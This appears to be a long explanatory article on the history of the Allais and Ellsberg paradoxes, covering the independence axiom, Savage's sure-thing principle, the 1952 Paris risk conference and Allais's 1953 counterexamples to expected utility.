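# The Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes: How Evidence Against Expected Utility Entered Economics

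## What is expected utility, and which of its axioms are in dispute?

The Allais paradox and the Ellsberg paradox are two small sets of choices between gambles. The French economist Maurice Allais published the first in 1953, and Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist and military analyst, published the second in 1961. In each, many thoughtful people choose in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Allais stated every probability as a number, while Ellsberg left some unknown. Both men were arguing about how a reasonable person may choose, and economists and psychologists later turned their examples into regular experiments.

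Expected utility rests on several axioms. The dispute here is mainly about the independence axiom, which applies to gambles with stated probabilities, and the closely related sure-thing principle, which applies to bets on events.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, or gamble, yields each of several outcomes with some probability. Its expected value is the average of its money prizes, each weighted by its probability. Early writers on probability held that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected value. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 with the case of a pauper who comes by a ticket offering an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be a fool to sell it for 9,000. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who retells the story in *The Foundations of Statistics*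 (1972; first edition 1954), agreed that the expected-value rule was at best a rule of thumb.

Bernoulli proposed averaging what the money is worth to the person, which economists call its utility. He suggested that utility is roughly the logarithm of total wealth, so an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. If the pauper starts with 100 ducats and sells the ticket, he has 9,100 ducats, with a utility of 3.96 (using base-10 logarithms). If he keeps it, he has an even chance of ending up with 100 ducats (utility 2) or 20,100 ducats (utility 4.30), for an average utility of 3.15. He should therefore sell, and should accept any offer above about 1,320 ducats. By the same calculation, a man who starts with a million ducats should keep the ticket.

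In general, a lottery $p$ that yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ has expected utility

$$EU(p) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

and the expected utility rule ranks lotteries by this number. The logarithm is no part of the rule. Savage thought it absurd at the extremes, since a man worth a million dollars with logarithmic utility would be content to toss a coin between ten thousand dollars and a hundred million. The function $u$ may have any shape that fits the person's tastes, and this freedom makes the theory hard to embarrass. Caution about money is no evidence against it: a person can turn down every fair bet and still maximise expected utility. To catch someone breaking the rule, one needs a pattern of choices that no utility function at all could produce.

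### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bernoulli assumed that a person should maximise average utility, but did not explain why they should not also care about the spread of the utilities or the worst of them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the averaging from conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. They added a proof in the 1947 edition. Later authors tidied the conditions. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses a version with three conditions that Savage and the economist Milton Friedman published in 1952.

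The first axiom is ordering. Given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. These preferences are also transitive, meaning that if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C. One defence of transitivity is that a person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would trade from one to the next, pay a little at some step, and end up with the lottery they started with and less money.

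The second axiom is continuity. If B lies between A and C in a person's ranking, then some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that the person would risk any outcome, however bad, for the sake of a gain if the chance of it were small enough. Many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

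The third condition is independence. If one lottery is preferred to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. Writing $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as", for all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \;\succsim\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r .$$

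By the theorem, a person's preferences meet the three conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale. The encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Utility in this sense represents how a person ranks gambles and need not measure pleasure.

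### What independence commits a person to

Suppose a coin toss decides your prize. On tails you get a bicycle. On heads you get either a watch or a camera, and you must choose which before the toss. Under the independence axiom, if you prefer the watch to the camera, you choose the watch, and you would still choose it if the tails prize were a car or nothing at all. The argument for the axiom is that heads and tails never happen together, so the tails prize can't make the watch better or worse. An opponent can reply that both outcomes are still possible when you choose, and that a person may reasonably care how the prizes combine, for instance whether they guarantee the same prize either way.

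Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys independence. The expected utility of the mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ is $\alpha\,EU(p) + (1-\alpha)\,EU(r)$. The mixture of $q$ and $r$ has the same term in $r$, so the ranking of the two mixtures depends only on how $p$ and $q$ compare. If someone's preferences violate independence, then no $u$ can represent them, even if they satisfy the other conditions.

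Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence condition in their book, despite its importance. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace its first appearance in print to 1950 papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. They write that its absence from the book caused great confusion until the French economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

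The independence axiom also relies on an implicit assumption, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery is one whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries, and a mixture of lotteries appears to be one. Suppose a ticket gives a 1/2 chance of winning a second ticket, which in turn has a 1/2 chance of paying 100 dollars. The theory treats it as identical to a single ticket with a 1/4 chance of 100 dollars, because the probabilities multiply to 1/4. Mongin observes that the usual mathematics builds in this reduction from the start, and so forces on people identifications that they "may not be able or willing to make". This makes any experiment harder to interpret. If a subject sees only one-stage gambles and her choices conflict with independence, she may be rejecting independence, or she may not see the one-stage and two-stage gambles as the same thing.

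Nearly everybody accepts a weaker condition, that preferences should respect first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every amount of money $x$, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving $x$ or more, and for some $x$ a higher chance. For example, a 30 per cent chance of 100 dollars dominates a 20 per cent chance of 100 dollars. Anyone who prefers more money to less and meets the three conditions will always prefer the dominating lottery, but a person can violate independence without ever choosing a dominated lottery.

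Savage considered an objection that exploits this gap. If two lotteries use the same set of tickets, and the second gives every ticket at least as large a cash prize as the first, virtually nobody would prefer a ticket in the first. But if the prizes are tickets in further lotteries, each at least as good in the person's eyes under the second scheme as under the first, the objector no longer finds the conclusion compelling. Savage replied that a cash prize is itself much like a lottery ticket, since nobody knows what will become of a person who receives a thousand dollars. He also gave the objector a rejoinder he had never heard anyone make, that a larger sum is plainly worth at least as much as a smaller one because one can always throw the difference away.

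### Savage's acts and the sure-thing principle

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries the probabilities are given, but this is true of few decisions outside a casino. Savage's theory covers decisions where the probabilities are not given. In his theory, a state is a full description of whatever the person is uncertain about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten.

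| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The table contains no probabilities. Savage wanted to derive them from the person's preferences, which required conditions on preferences between acts. He introduced the main condition with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and, apart from the assumption of ordering, knew of no other principle of decision that people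 accept so readily.

Its formal version concerns acts that partly coincide. Let $E$ be an event, that is, a set of states, and consider four acts:

| Act | If $E$ occurs | If $E$ does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | X | Z |
| $g$ | Y | Z |
| $f'$ | X | W |
| $g'$ | Y | W |

Whoever prefers $f$ to $g$ must prefer $f'$ to $g'$. The two acts in each pair pay the same amount, Z or W, if $E$ does not occur, so that amount must not affect the choice. Savage labelled this postulate P2. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he meant the informal principle to support a second postulate, that learning an event has occurred does not change how a person ranks consequences. Nearly all later writers use "sure-thing principle" for P2 alone, which is the postulate the paradoxes call into question.

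### Reading probabilities off bets

A subjective probability is a number for a person's degree of belief. Savage distrusted asking people for such numbers and proposed to infer them from what people choose. Somebody has taken two eggs, one brown and one white, from the icebox. An experimenter offers a choice of two bets:

1. one dollar if the brown egg is good, otherwise nothing;
2. one dollar if the white egg is good, otherwise nothing.

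The experimenter will replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so only the dollar hangs on the choice. If the person takes the first bet, Savage concludes that the brown egg is more probably good in that person's opinion. In symbols, with $B$ for "the brown egg is good" and $W$ for "the white egg is good", preferring the first bet means

$$P(B)\,u(1) + [1-P(B)]\,u(0) \;>\; P(W)\,u(1) + [1-P(W)]\,u(0),$$

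and since a dollar is better than nothing, this reduces to $P(B) > P(W)$. To pass from "more probable" to a number, one can compare the egg with a coin that the person firmly believes to be fair. Three tosses can fall in eight equally likely patterns. A person who is indifferent between betting on the brown egg and betting on seven of the eight patterns gives the brown egg a probability of 7/8.

The inference works only if the choices are consistent. The size of the prize must not affect the choice, so someone who backs the brown egg for a dollar must also back it for a penny. Adding the same consolation prize to both bets must not affect it either. If both bets also pay a dollar when both eggs are rotten, the probability of winning rises by the same amount for each, so the person must still back the brown egg. The sure-thing principle requires this, because the two bets pay the same as each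 other if both eggs are rotten, whether that is nothing or a dollar. If the person did switch, no assignment of probabilities could fit both choices. Ellsberg built one of his examples on that possibility.

Savage proved that people whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates behave as if they assigned a single probability to each event and a utility to each consequence, and maximised expected utility.

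### Why independence and the sure-thing principle are easy to confuse

Both conditions require a person to ignore what two options have in common, and people in the 1950s debate often treated them as the same. According to Mongin, Savage did not distinguish them carefully in his 1952 paper with Friedman, and Allais aimed his example at "Savage's independence principle" although the condition that applied to his lotteries was von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

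Independence applies to lotteries, while the sure-thing principle applies to acts. Independence involves mixing lotteries in numerical proportions, so it has no meaning until the probabilities are given, and it has no bearing on simple gambles without the reduction of compound lotteries. The sure-thing principle involves replacing a consequence that two acts share with another. It requires no probabilities or two-stage gambles, but it does require a list of states showing where the acts coincide. Savage derived independence as a theorem from the sure-thing principle and his other postulates. Fishburn and Wakker conclude that the two are equivalent under known probabilities, though the proof is less elementary than people have sometimes thought.

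Independence and the sure-thing principle are equivalent only when the probabilities are known. A person may obey independence whenever the probabilities are known and still violate the sure-thing principle when they are not. Evidence about how people treat unknown probabilities therefore does not settle how they treat known ones.

### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, as with dice or a numbered lottery, from uncertainty, where they are not. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather records for the region, but she must still judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day.

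For someone who obeys Savage's postulates, the distinction between known and unknown odds makes no difference to choice, because that person uses their own probabilities just as they would use the printed odds in a lottery. Savage noticed, though, that people feel more "sure" of some probabilities than of others. He also discussed an urn known only to hold two balls, each either white or black. The chance that it holds one of each seems to be 1/3 if the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) are treated as equally likely, but 1/2 if each ball is separately treated as equally likely to be white or black. Savage declined to choose between the answers.

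Ellsberg later used the term "ambiguity" for situations in which information about the probabilities is too thin or vague for confidence in any single estimate. Ambiguity falls between risk and complete ignorance. It is absent from Allais's examples, where the probabilities are known.

### Two ways to read the theory

An axiom about preferences can be descriptive, a claim about how people choose, or normative, a claim about how a rational person should choose. Savage explained the difference by comparison with logic. Logic describes human reasoning only crudely, because people often make mistakes, but those mistakes don't make it a worse standard for checking one's own beliefs. He saw his postulates in the same way, granting that expected utility makes predictions that anyone can observe to be false. He wanted the theory chiefly to check his own decisions.

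Counting how many people violate an axiom directly tests the descriptive claim but leaves the normative one open. To test the normative claim, Savage proposed that readers ask themselves how they would react if they noticed that they were violating the axiom. He used transitivity as an example. Whenever he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found his beliefs in contradiction, and he had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. On this test, a violation supports the axiom if the chooser is glad to correct it and counts against the axiom if the chooser understands it and keeps it.

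## Why had economists accepted expected utility by 1952, and what happened in Paris?

Few economists used expected utility in the early 1940s. Over the previous decade, economists had been removing measurable utility from their theory, because a ranking of goods was enough to explain what consumers buy, and Bernoulli's formula needs more than a ranking. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* dates the recovery to the mid-1940s, when von Neumann and Morgenstern based utility numbers on preferences between gambles. By 1952 the theory had determined defenders at the University of Chicago, at MIT and at the Cowles Commission, an institute for mathematical economics, but they had not convinced the whole profession. Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014) cites a letter of 14 May 1952 in which Robert Solow of MIT told William Baumol, himself a critic, that he and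 many others were sceptical of the new utility index.

### What the 1947 appendix offered

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix contained a proof and also gave economists a way to measure utility, the same one used earlier for the traveller's three cities. Moscati applies it to money in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Suppose 500 dollars has a utility of 0 and 1,000 dollars has a utility of 1. If a person is indifferent between 600 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 1,000 dollars and a 0.4 chance of 500 dollars, then 600 dollars has a utility of 0.6 for that person.

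Savage and Milton Friedman saw that such numbers also made the theory testable. They had met in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University and were by then colleagues at Chicago, and in 1948 they published one of the first articles in the theory's favour. Suppose the same person is indifferent between 1,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of 10,000 dollars and a 0.8 chance of 500. Then $0.2\,u(10{,}000) = 1$, so 10,000 dollars has a utility of 5. The person should then be indifferent between 600 dollars for certain and a 0.12 chance of 10,000 dollars (otherwise 500), because $0.12 \times 5 = 0.6$. A clear preference either way would contradict the theory. Their friend Frederick Mosteller soon ran an experiment of this kind with Philip Nogee, and Savage and Friedman read the results as favourable.

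Friedman and Savage's 1948 article also tried to explain why some people buy both insurance, which means paying to avoid a risk, and lottery tickets, which means paying to take one. They answered that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last up to some level of wealth, and more than the last beyond it. They were using expected utility as a description of behaviour, to be judged by how well it accounted for what people do.

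Neither the appendix nor this article contained the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker explain how von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it without meaning to. In their book, a "utility" is a whole class of lotteries among which a person is indifferent, and they mix these classes directly, as if adding weights. Adding weights makes sense because swapping one stone for another of equal weight leaves the total on the scale unchanged. Mixing the classes requires a similar assumption about lotteries, that a person who is indifferent between $p$ and $p'$ is also indifferent between $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ and $\alpha p' + (1-\alpha) r$. This is the independence axiom, stated for indifference, and nothing in experience guarantees it. Norman Dalkey pointed this out in a 1949 paper that went largely unnoticed.

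Friedman and Savage made a mistake at the same point. They claimed it was enough to assume a weaker condition, that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better one or below the worse one. But a person can satisfy that condition and still have no expected utility function.

Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission, one of the first to print the axiom, took a different view. His 1950 article identified the axioms with rational behaviour itself, an approach he had taken since reviewing von Neumann and Morgenstern's book in 1946. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Marschak remarked in that review that their theory required the economic man to be a statistical man as well, while the statistician Abraham Wald was asking statisticians to think like economic men. Savage, like Wald, started from statistics. He wanted to teach statisticians how to decide rationally, and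 a rule of conduct is more useful for that than a description of how people usually behave.

### How Samuelson changed his mind

The most formidable critic was Paul Samuelson of MIT. He wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, according to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016). Heukelom reads a remark Samuelson published that year as an allusion to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemaic astronomers added to make their system fit the planets. From May to September Samuelson debated the theory by letter with Savage, Friedman and Marschak, and by 1952 he was one of the firmest supporters of expected utility.

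Several of the arguments in those letters failed. The blog post *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's research, describes Samuelson as regarding expected utility as only a convenient approximation. Friedman and Savage's explanation of insurance and lottery tickets did not impress him. He said Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

According to the post, one sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage finally persuaded Samuelson. Savage asked him to compare two actions, I and II. Whatever happens, the consequence of I is never preferred to that of II, and in at least one possible event the consequence of II is preferred. Any sane person, Savage wrote, would then prefer II.

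For sums of money, Savage's sentence is the harmless principle of dominance, but if the consequences may also be lottery tickets, it yields independence. Suppose you prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, and a coin toss decides what you get. Action II gives you $p$ on heads and a third lottery $r$ on tails, while action I gives you $q$ on heads and $r$ on tails. On tails the two are the same, and on heads II is better, so by Savage's sentence you must prefer II. That is the independence axiom for an even mixture, and biased coins give the remaining cases. The argument depends on extending the principle from money to tickets, the step that the objector in Savage's later book found less than compelling. Mongin infers from the letters that before 1950 Samuelson had asked little more of a rational person than a consistent ranking and respect for dominance. If so, he already accepted dominance, and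 Savage's sentence led him from it to independence, which he had resisted.

Fishburn and Wakker give a slightly different account, in which Marschak first showed Samuelson the independence axiom and Savage then won him over with a book-making argument. Such an argument shows that a person who breaks a rule would accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In the summer of 1950 Samuelson found a reason he liked better, which was that a lottery's prizes exclude one another and so can't make each other more useful in the way that a right shoe makes a left one more useful. He later wrote that he had brooded over the "magic words" *mutually exclusive*, which were already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

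The two accounts differ about what finally persuaded Samuelson, but the reasoning is much the same in both. The chooser considers the possible events one at a time and, within each, ignores what might have happened instead. Samuelson credited Savage in print.

Samuelson pointed out the slip of 1948 to Savage, who acknowledged the debt in a 1951 footnote. According to Moscati, the exchange also led Savage to revise his own reasons for supporting the theory. The editorial note to a 1952 discussion of independence in *Econometrica* mistakenly credited the axiom to Samuelson, and several later authors repeated the error.

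Samuelson's conversion had nothing to do with new evidence about how people choose. He accepted a claim about what a sane person would prefer.

### The Paris conference

From 12 to 17 May 1952 the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, the French state research organisation, held a conference in Paris on the theory of risk. Savage spent some months of that year in the city on a Guggenheim Fellowship. According to Heukelom, Savage had written to Allais on 20 December 1951 to ask for comments on a manuscript, and Allais's surviving letters to Savage begin in March 1952. Allais had also been writing to Baumol, who did not attend. Heukelom could not establish why, but suggests that Baumol may have lacked the money or the time.

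Mongin, who has studied the proceedings more closely than anyone before him, finds two camps. Samuelson, Savage, Marschak, Friedman and nearly all the other Americans defended expected utility, and Allais called the whole group the American School. Among the Europeans, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian pioneer of subjective probability, supported the theory but said little in its defence, and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch was mildly favourable. The only opponents were three Frenchmen, Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. All three had trained as economic engineers, and Massé and Morlat worked for the state power company, Électricité de France.

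Savage presented his axioms for subjective expected utility, apparently the first time most participants had met them. Samuelson put the independence axiom at the centre of his paper and argued for it energetically. Fishburn and Wakker think this paper made economists generally aware that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed the axiom without stating it. Allais gave two papers, one on general economic equilibrium under risk and one on individual choice, and in the discussions he kept returning to his quarrel with the Americans. In his closing address, Frisch named Allais as the representative of the dissenting position.

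Defenders of expected utility conceded that people do not always follow it. Marschak distinguished early on between descriptive and normative uses of the theory, and defended it unmodified only for normative use. He found it "too rigid" as a description, and thought it would have to become part of a theory in which a person's choices vary somewhat at random. Savage called his axioms principles of conduct that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene", and said only that real behaviour sometimes agrees with them. Allais quickly took this up, saying that Savage freely granted that the theory did not apply to real men, and Savage did not dispute this.

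Samuelson was blunter, telling the meeting that the hypothesis was "rather insignificant" as an account of how real people behave. He gave up its empirical validity and proposed to defend its normative interest. This suited Allais, who replied that the problem lay "here and nowhere else", in whether a rational man should follow the hypothesis. Only Friedman made a sustained attempt to turn the discussion back to empirical generalisations, and the replies were terse.

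These exchanges count against what Mongin calls the "normative retreat", a story several historians have told. In that story, the early followers of von Neumann and Morgenstern offered expected utility as a description, then fell back on calling it a norm after Allais's counterexamples had shown the description to be false. But Marschak and Samuelson had limited or abandoned the descriptive claim before Allais published any counterexample. The story partly fits Savage, who used the theory as a description in 1948 and as a standard for his own decisions in 1954, but he had made most of this change by the time he presented his Paris paper.

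Heukelom instead groups Allais with Samuelson and Baumol, as economists who treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observation could refute, against von Neumann, Savage and Friedman, who took axioms to be general characterisations. That may fit the Samuelson of early 1950, but it is hard to reconcile with what Samuelson said in Paris or with Allais's own statement of the problem. Decision theorists had seen the dispute as normative before historians took it up. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) describes the famous encounter between Allais and Savage as concerning the normative standing of the independence axiom.

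### Morlat's guillotine

Massé and Morlat's joint paper contained a counterexample to independence built from two pairs of choices. Morlat offered another during the discussion of Allais's and Samuelson's papers, and Mongin, who thinks it may be the better of the two, has rescued it from the proceedings. The chooser faces options A and B, and then options C and D:

| Option | Guillotined | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
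|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| B | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| D | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat said that many men considered reasonable prefer A to B but D to C. When choosing between A and B, they will not double a small risk of death for a million francs. When choosing between C and D, the two risks of death seem nearly the same to them, and they will be much richer with D if they survive. He had put the problem to many people and got this answer, which he did not consider unreasonable.

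No utility function fits both choices. Writing $u(\dagger)$ for the utility of being guillotined, the difference between A and B is

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = 0.01\,[u(1{,}000) - u(\dagger)] - 0.5\,[u(1{,}000{,}000) - u(2{,}000)],$$

and the difference between C and D comes to exactly the same expression. Whoever prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. The second pair is simply the first with a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs turned into a 48 per cent chance of the guillotine, in both options alike. Under independence a change that is common to both options can't reverse the preference between them, provided that the chooser also accepts the reduction of compound lotteries.

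Treating death as infinitely bad, so that ordinary utility numbers do not apply, does not save the theory. Someone who saw death that way would take the smaller risk of death each time, choosing A and then C. Morlat's people choose D, so they accept a little extra risk of death for money, and how willing they are to do so depends on how much risk they already face.

This was weak evidence about behaviour, since Morlat gave no numbers and chose for himself whom to ask. But he used the example to show that a person could hold this pair of preferences without being foolish. Savage later cited it in his book. As far as Mongin can tell, Allais never mentioned it.

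### The lunch with Savage, and the date of the paradox

Allais put one or more choice problems to Savage on the fringes of the conference, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Retellings usually place this at lunch, though Mongin speaks only of an encounter. Savage admitted in his 1954 book that he had at first chosen as Allais expected. This confirms that he violated his theory, but not which problems Allais gave him that day.

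Allais apparently did not present his paradox at the conference, although many people have assumed he did. The printed papers and discussions include the two counterexamples from Massé and Morlat but none from Allais. The confusion arose from how the paradox was published. In 1953 it appeared in a long memoir by Allais, which the editor bound into the same volume as the proceedings, and in an *Econometrica* article that Allais had extracted from the memoir. He had worked on the memoir in the summer of 1952, after the conference.

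The documents therefore show that the paradox existed by the summer of 1952. How much earlier it existed has to be inferred. Jallais and Pradier (2005), in *The Allais Paradox and its Immediate Consequences for Expected Utility Theory*, accept the common view that it was among the problems Allais put to Savage in May. They think it probably did not circulate earlier, although Allais sometimes suggested that it had. As Mongin reports it, their argument concerns when other people first saw the paradox, so Allais could have thought of it earlier. He was already working on his critique by then. In a letter to Baumol of 20 September 1951, he referred to an article that Heukelom identifies with the work published in 1953. If that is right, a version of the critique existed eight months before the conference, but it may not have included the paradox.

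It is also unclear whether Allais took the idea from his compatriots. Like Morlat's example, his has two pairs of options, and the pairs differ only in a component that both options in a pair share. He had also been in the room. But Massé and Morlat left no testimony about this, and Jallais and Pradier neither confirm nor reject the influence. They add that inventing such examples was a common mathematical exercise among the French at the time, which makes the resemblance weak evidence of borrowing. The Americans seem to have first encountered such examples in Paris.

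Mongin conjectures that Allais turned to examples because his abstract arguments at the conference had failed to persuade. Allais had used a good deal of mathematics there, hoping to answer the axiomatists in their own terms, but Savage and Samuelson did not change their minds, and the uncommitted were merely polite. Allais wrote to Savage again on 19 May, two days after the conference ended, and kept writing until the end of December. In December Savage drew a curve of his own utility for money to send him, and on 10 March 1953 he wrote the long letter that largely ended the exchange. By then Allais had finished the memoir, which he says at the outset he wrote to refute Savage more thoroughly than he had in May.

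## What did Allais argue in his 1953 paper?

Allais (1953) argued in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* ("The Behaviour of the Rational Man in the Face of Risk") that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. *Econometrica* printed the article in French. Allais extracted it from his memoir, keeping all of the criticism of the American School but only part of the positive theory of choice. He regretted this cut, according to Mongin. It made the counterexamples more prominent, and one of them became known as the Allais paradox.

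### The four lotteries

Allais asked his readers to choose between lotteries A and B, and then between lotteries C and D. The prizes were in French francs.

| Lottery | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

These were very large sums. Savage put the exchange rate at 350 francs to the dollar, and Heukelom calculates from this that 100 million francs was worth about $285,000 in 1952, and 500 million about $1.4 million.

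Allais held that a very prudent person will choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, while B adds a chance of a larger one but carries a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. With C and D, the person will probably get nothing either way, and a 10 per cent chance is almost as good as an 11 per cent chance, so they choose D because its prize is five times as large. The person knows every probability, so distrust of vague odds can't explain these choices.

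Expected utility can account for either choice alone, but not for both together. Suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting 100 million francs has a utility of 1. A person who prefers A to B must then give 500 million a utility below 1.1, as someone may do if they feel that the first 100 million would satisfy nearly every wish. A person who prefers D to C must give 500 million a utility above 1.1.

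The contradiction does not depend on that scale. If a person who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then, writing prizes in millions,

$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and adding $0.89\,u(0)$ to both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0).$$

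The left side is the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so the person must prefer C. Choosing A and D is therefore inconsistent with every utility function, however rich the person already is. The same steps with the inequality reversed rule out choosing B and C, so the theory allows only A with C or B with D.

### Where independence enters

This derivation counts against expected utility as a whole. To direct it at the independence axiom, one has to rewrite the lotteries so that the part they share is visible. Let L be a ticket with a 10/11 chance of 500 million francs and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11 per cent chance of holding L amounts to a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, so the four lotteries become:

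| Lottery | With 11% probability | With 89% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | ticket L | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | nothing |
| D | ticket L | nothing |

In each pair, the two options now differ only in the 11 per cent column, where one gives 100 million francs for certain and the other gives ticket L. Both options in a pair have the same 89 per cent column, which contains 100 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, a person who prefers 100 million to L must choose A and C, and a person who prefers L must choose B and D. Someone who picks A and D violates independence, because their choice between 100 million and L changes with the outcome the two options share.

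The rewriting relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, because B and D now contain a ticket in a further lottery. It also splits the certain 100 million of A into an 11 per cent chance and an 89 per cent chance of the same prize, which Mongin suspects is questionable too. A defender of independence could therefore blame one of these steps for the contradiction. Allais never mentioned the reduction principle. He came closest in remarking that some of the people who choose A and D know the probability calculus well, which implies that they could multiply the probabilities and would keep their choices.

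### The general form, and a second counterexample

Allais's numbers are one example of a wider pattern, which the decision researchers Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson put in algebraic form in 1979. They called it the common consequence effect, with "consequence" meaning outcome. Later theorists defined it more broadly. Let $x$ be a sum of money and let $Q$, $M$ and $M'$ be lotteries, where $M$ dominates $M'$.

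| | With probability $p$ | With probability $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $x$ | $M$ |
| First choice, riskier option | $Q$ | $M$ |
| Second choice, safer option | $x$ | $M'$ |
| Second choice, riskier option | $Q$ | $M'$ |

The effect occurs when people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, so they take more risk when the part common to both options gets worse. In Allais's case, $p = 0.11$, $x$ is 100 million francs, $Q$ is ticket L, $M$ is 100 million for certain and $M'$ is nothing. The effect can occur even when neither option is certain, because $M$ may itself be a gamble. Morlat's guillotine example is another case, because it also depends on worsening a part that both options share.

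Allais followed the paradox with another counterexample, aimed at the version of independence that Samuelson had defended in Paris. The common ratio effect, in which a preference reverses when the winning probabilities of both options are scaled down by the same factor, derives from this example. Allais's own example was more complicated, and as far as Mongin knows, no experimenter has tested it. In a simpler case, a person might prefer 100 million francs for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 500 million. If both probabilities are divided by ten, the choice is between a 10 per cent chance of 100 million and an 8 per cent chance of 500 million, and many people would then choose the larger prize.

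If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference means that $u(100) > 0.8\,u(500)$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives $0.1\,u(100) > 0.08\,u(500)$, so under expected utility the person must also prefer the smaller prize in the second pair. The independence axiom implies the same preference without using utilities, because each option in the second pair is a 10 per cent chance of playing the corresponding option in the first and a 90 per cent chance of nothing.

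In general, one option pays $x$ with probability $p$ and the other pays a larger sum $y$ with a smaller probability $q$. Scaling $p$ and $q$ to $\alpha p$ and $\alpha q$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, leaves their ratio unchanged, and that ratio is the only thing about the probabilities that matters to someone who maximises expected utility. In the paradox, multiplying every chance of winning by 0.11 turns the choice between 100 million for certain and ticket L into the choice between C and D.

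### The real man and the rational man

According to Mongin's reconstruction of the article, these examples are the last step of Allais's four-step argument. The argument starts from a point Allais believed his opponents had already conceded, that expected utility does not describe the "real man". He claimed that everybody agreed on this, including the American School, which was only a slight exaggeration after what Marschak, Savage and Samuelson had admitted in Paris. Allais therefore did not need a counterexample to show that people break the theory's rules.

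Allais argued that axioms cannot settle whether the "rational man" must maximise expected utility. Anyone who doubts this claim can equally doubt that a rational person must accept axioms that imply it. The axioms only restate the claim, so it still has to be shown to be true.

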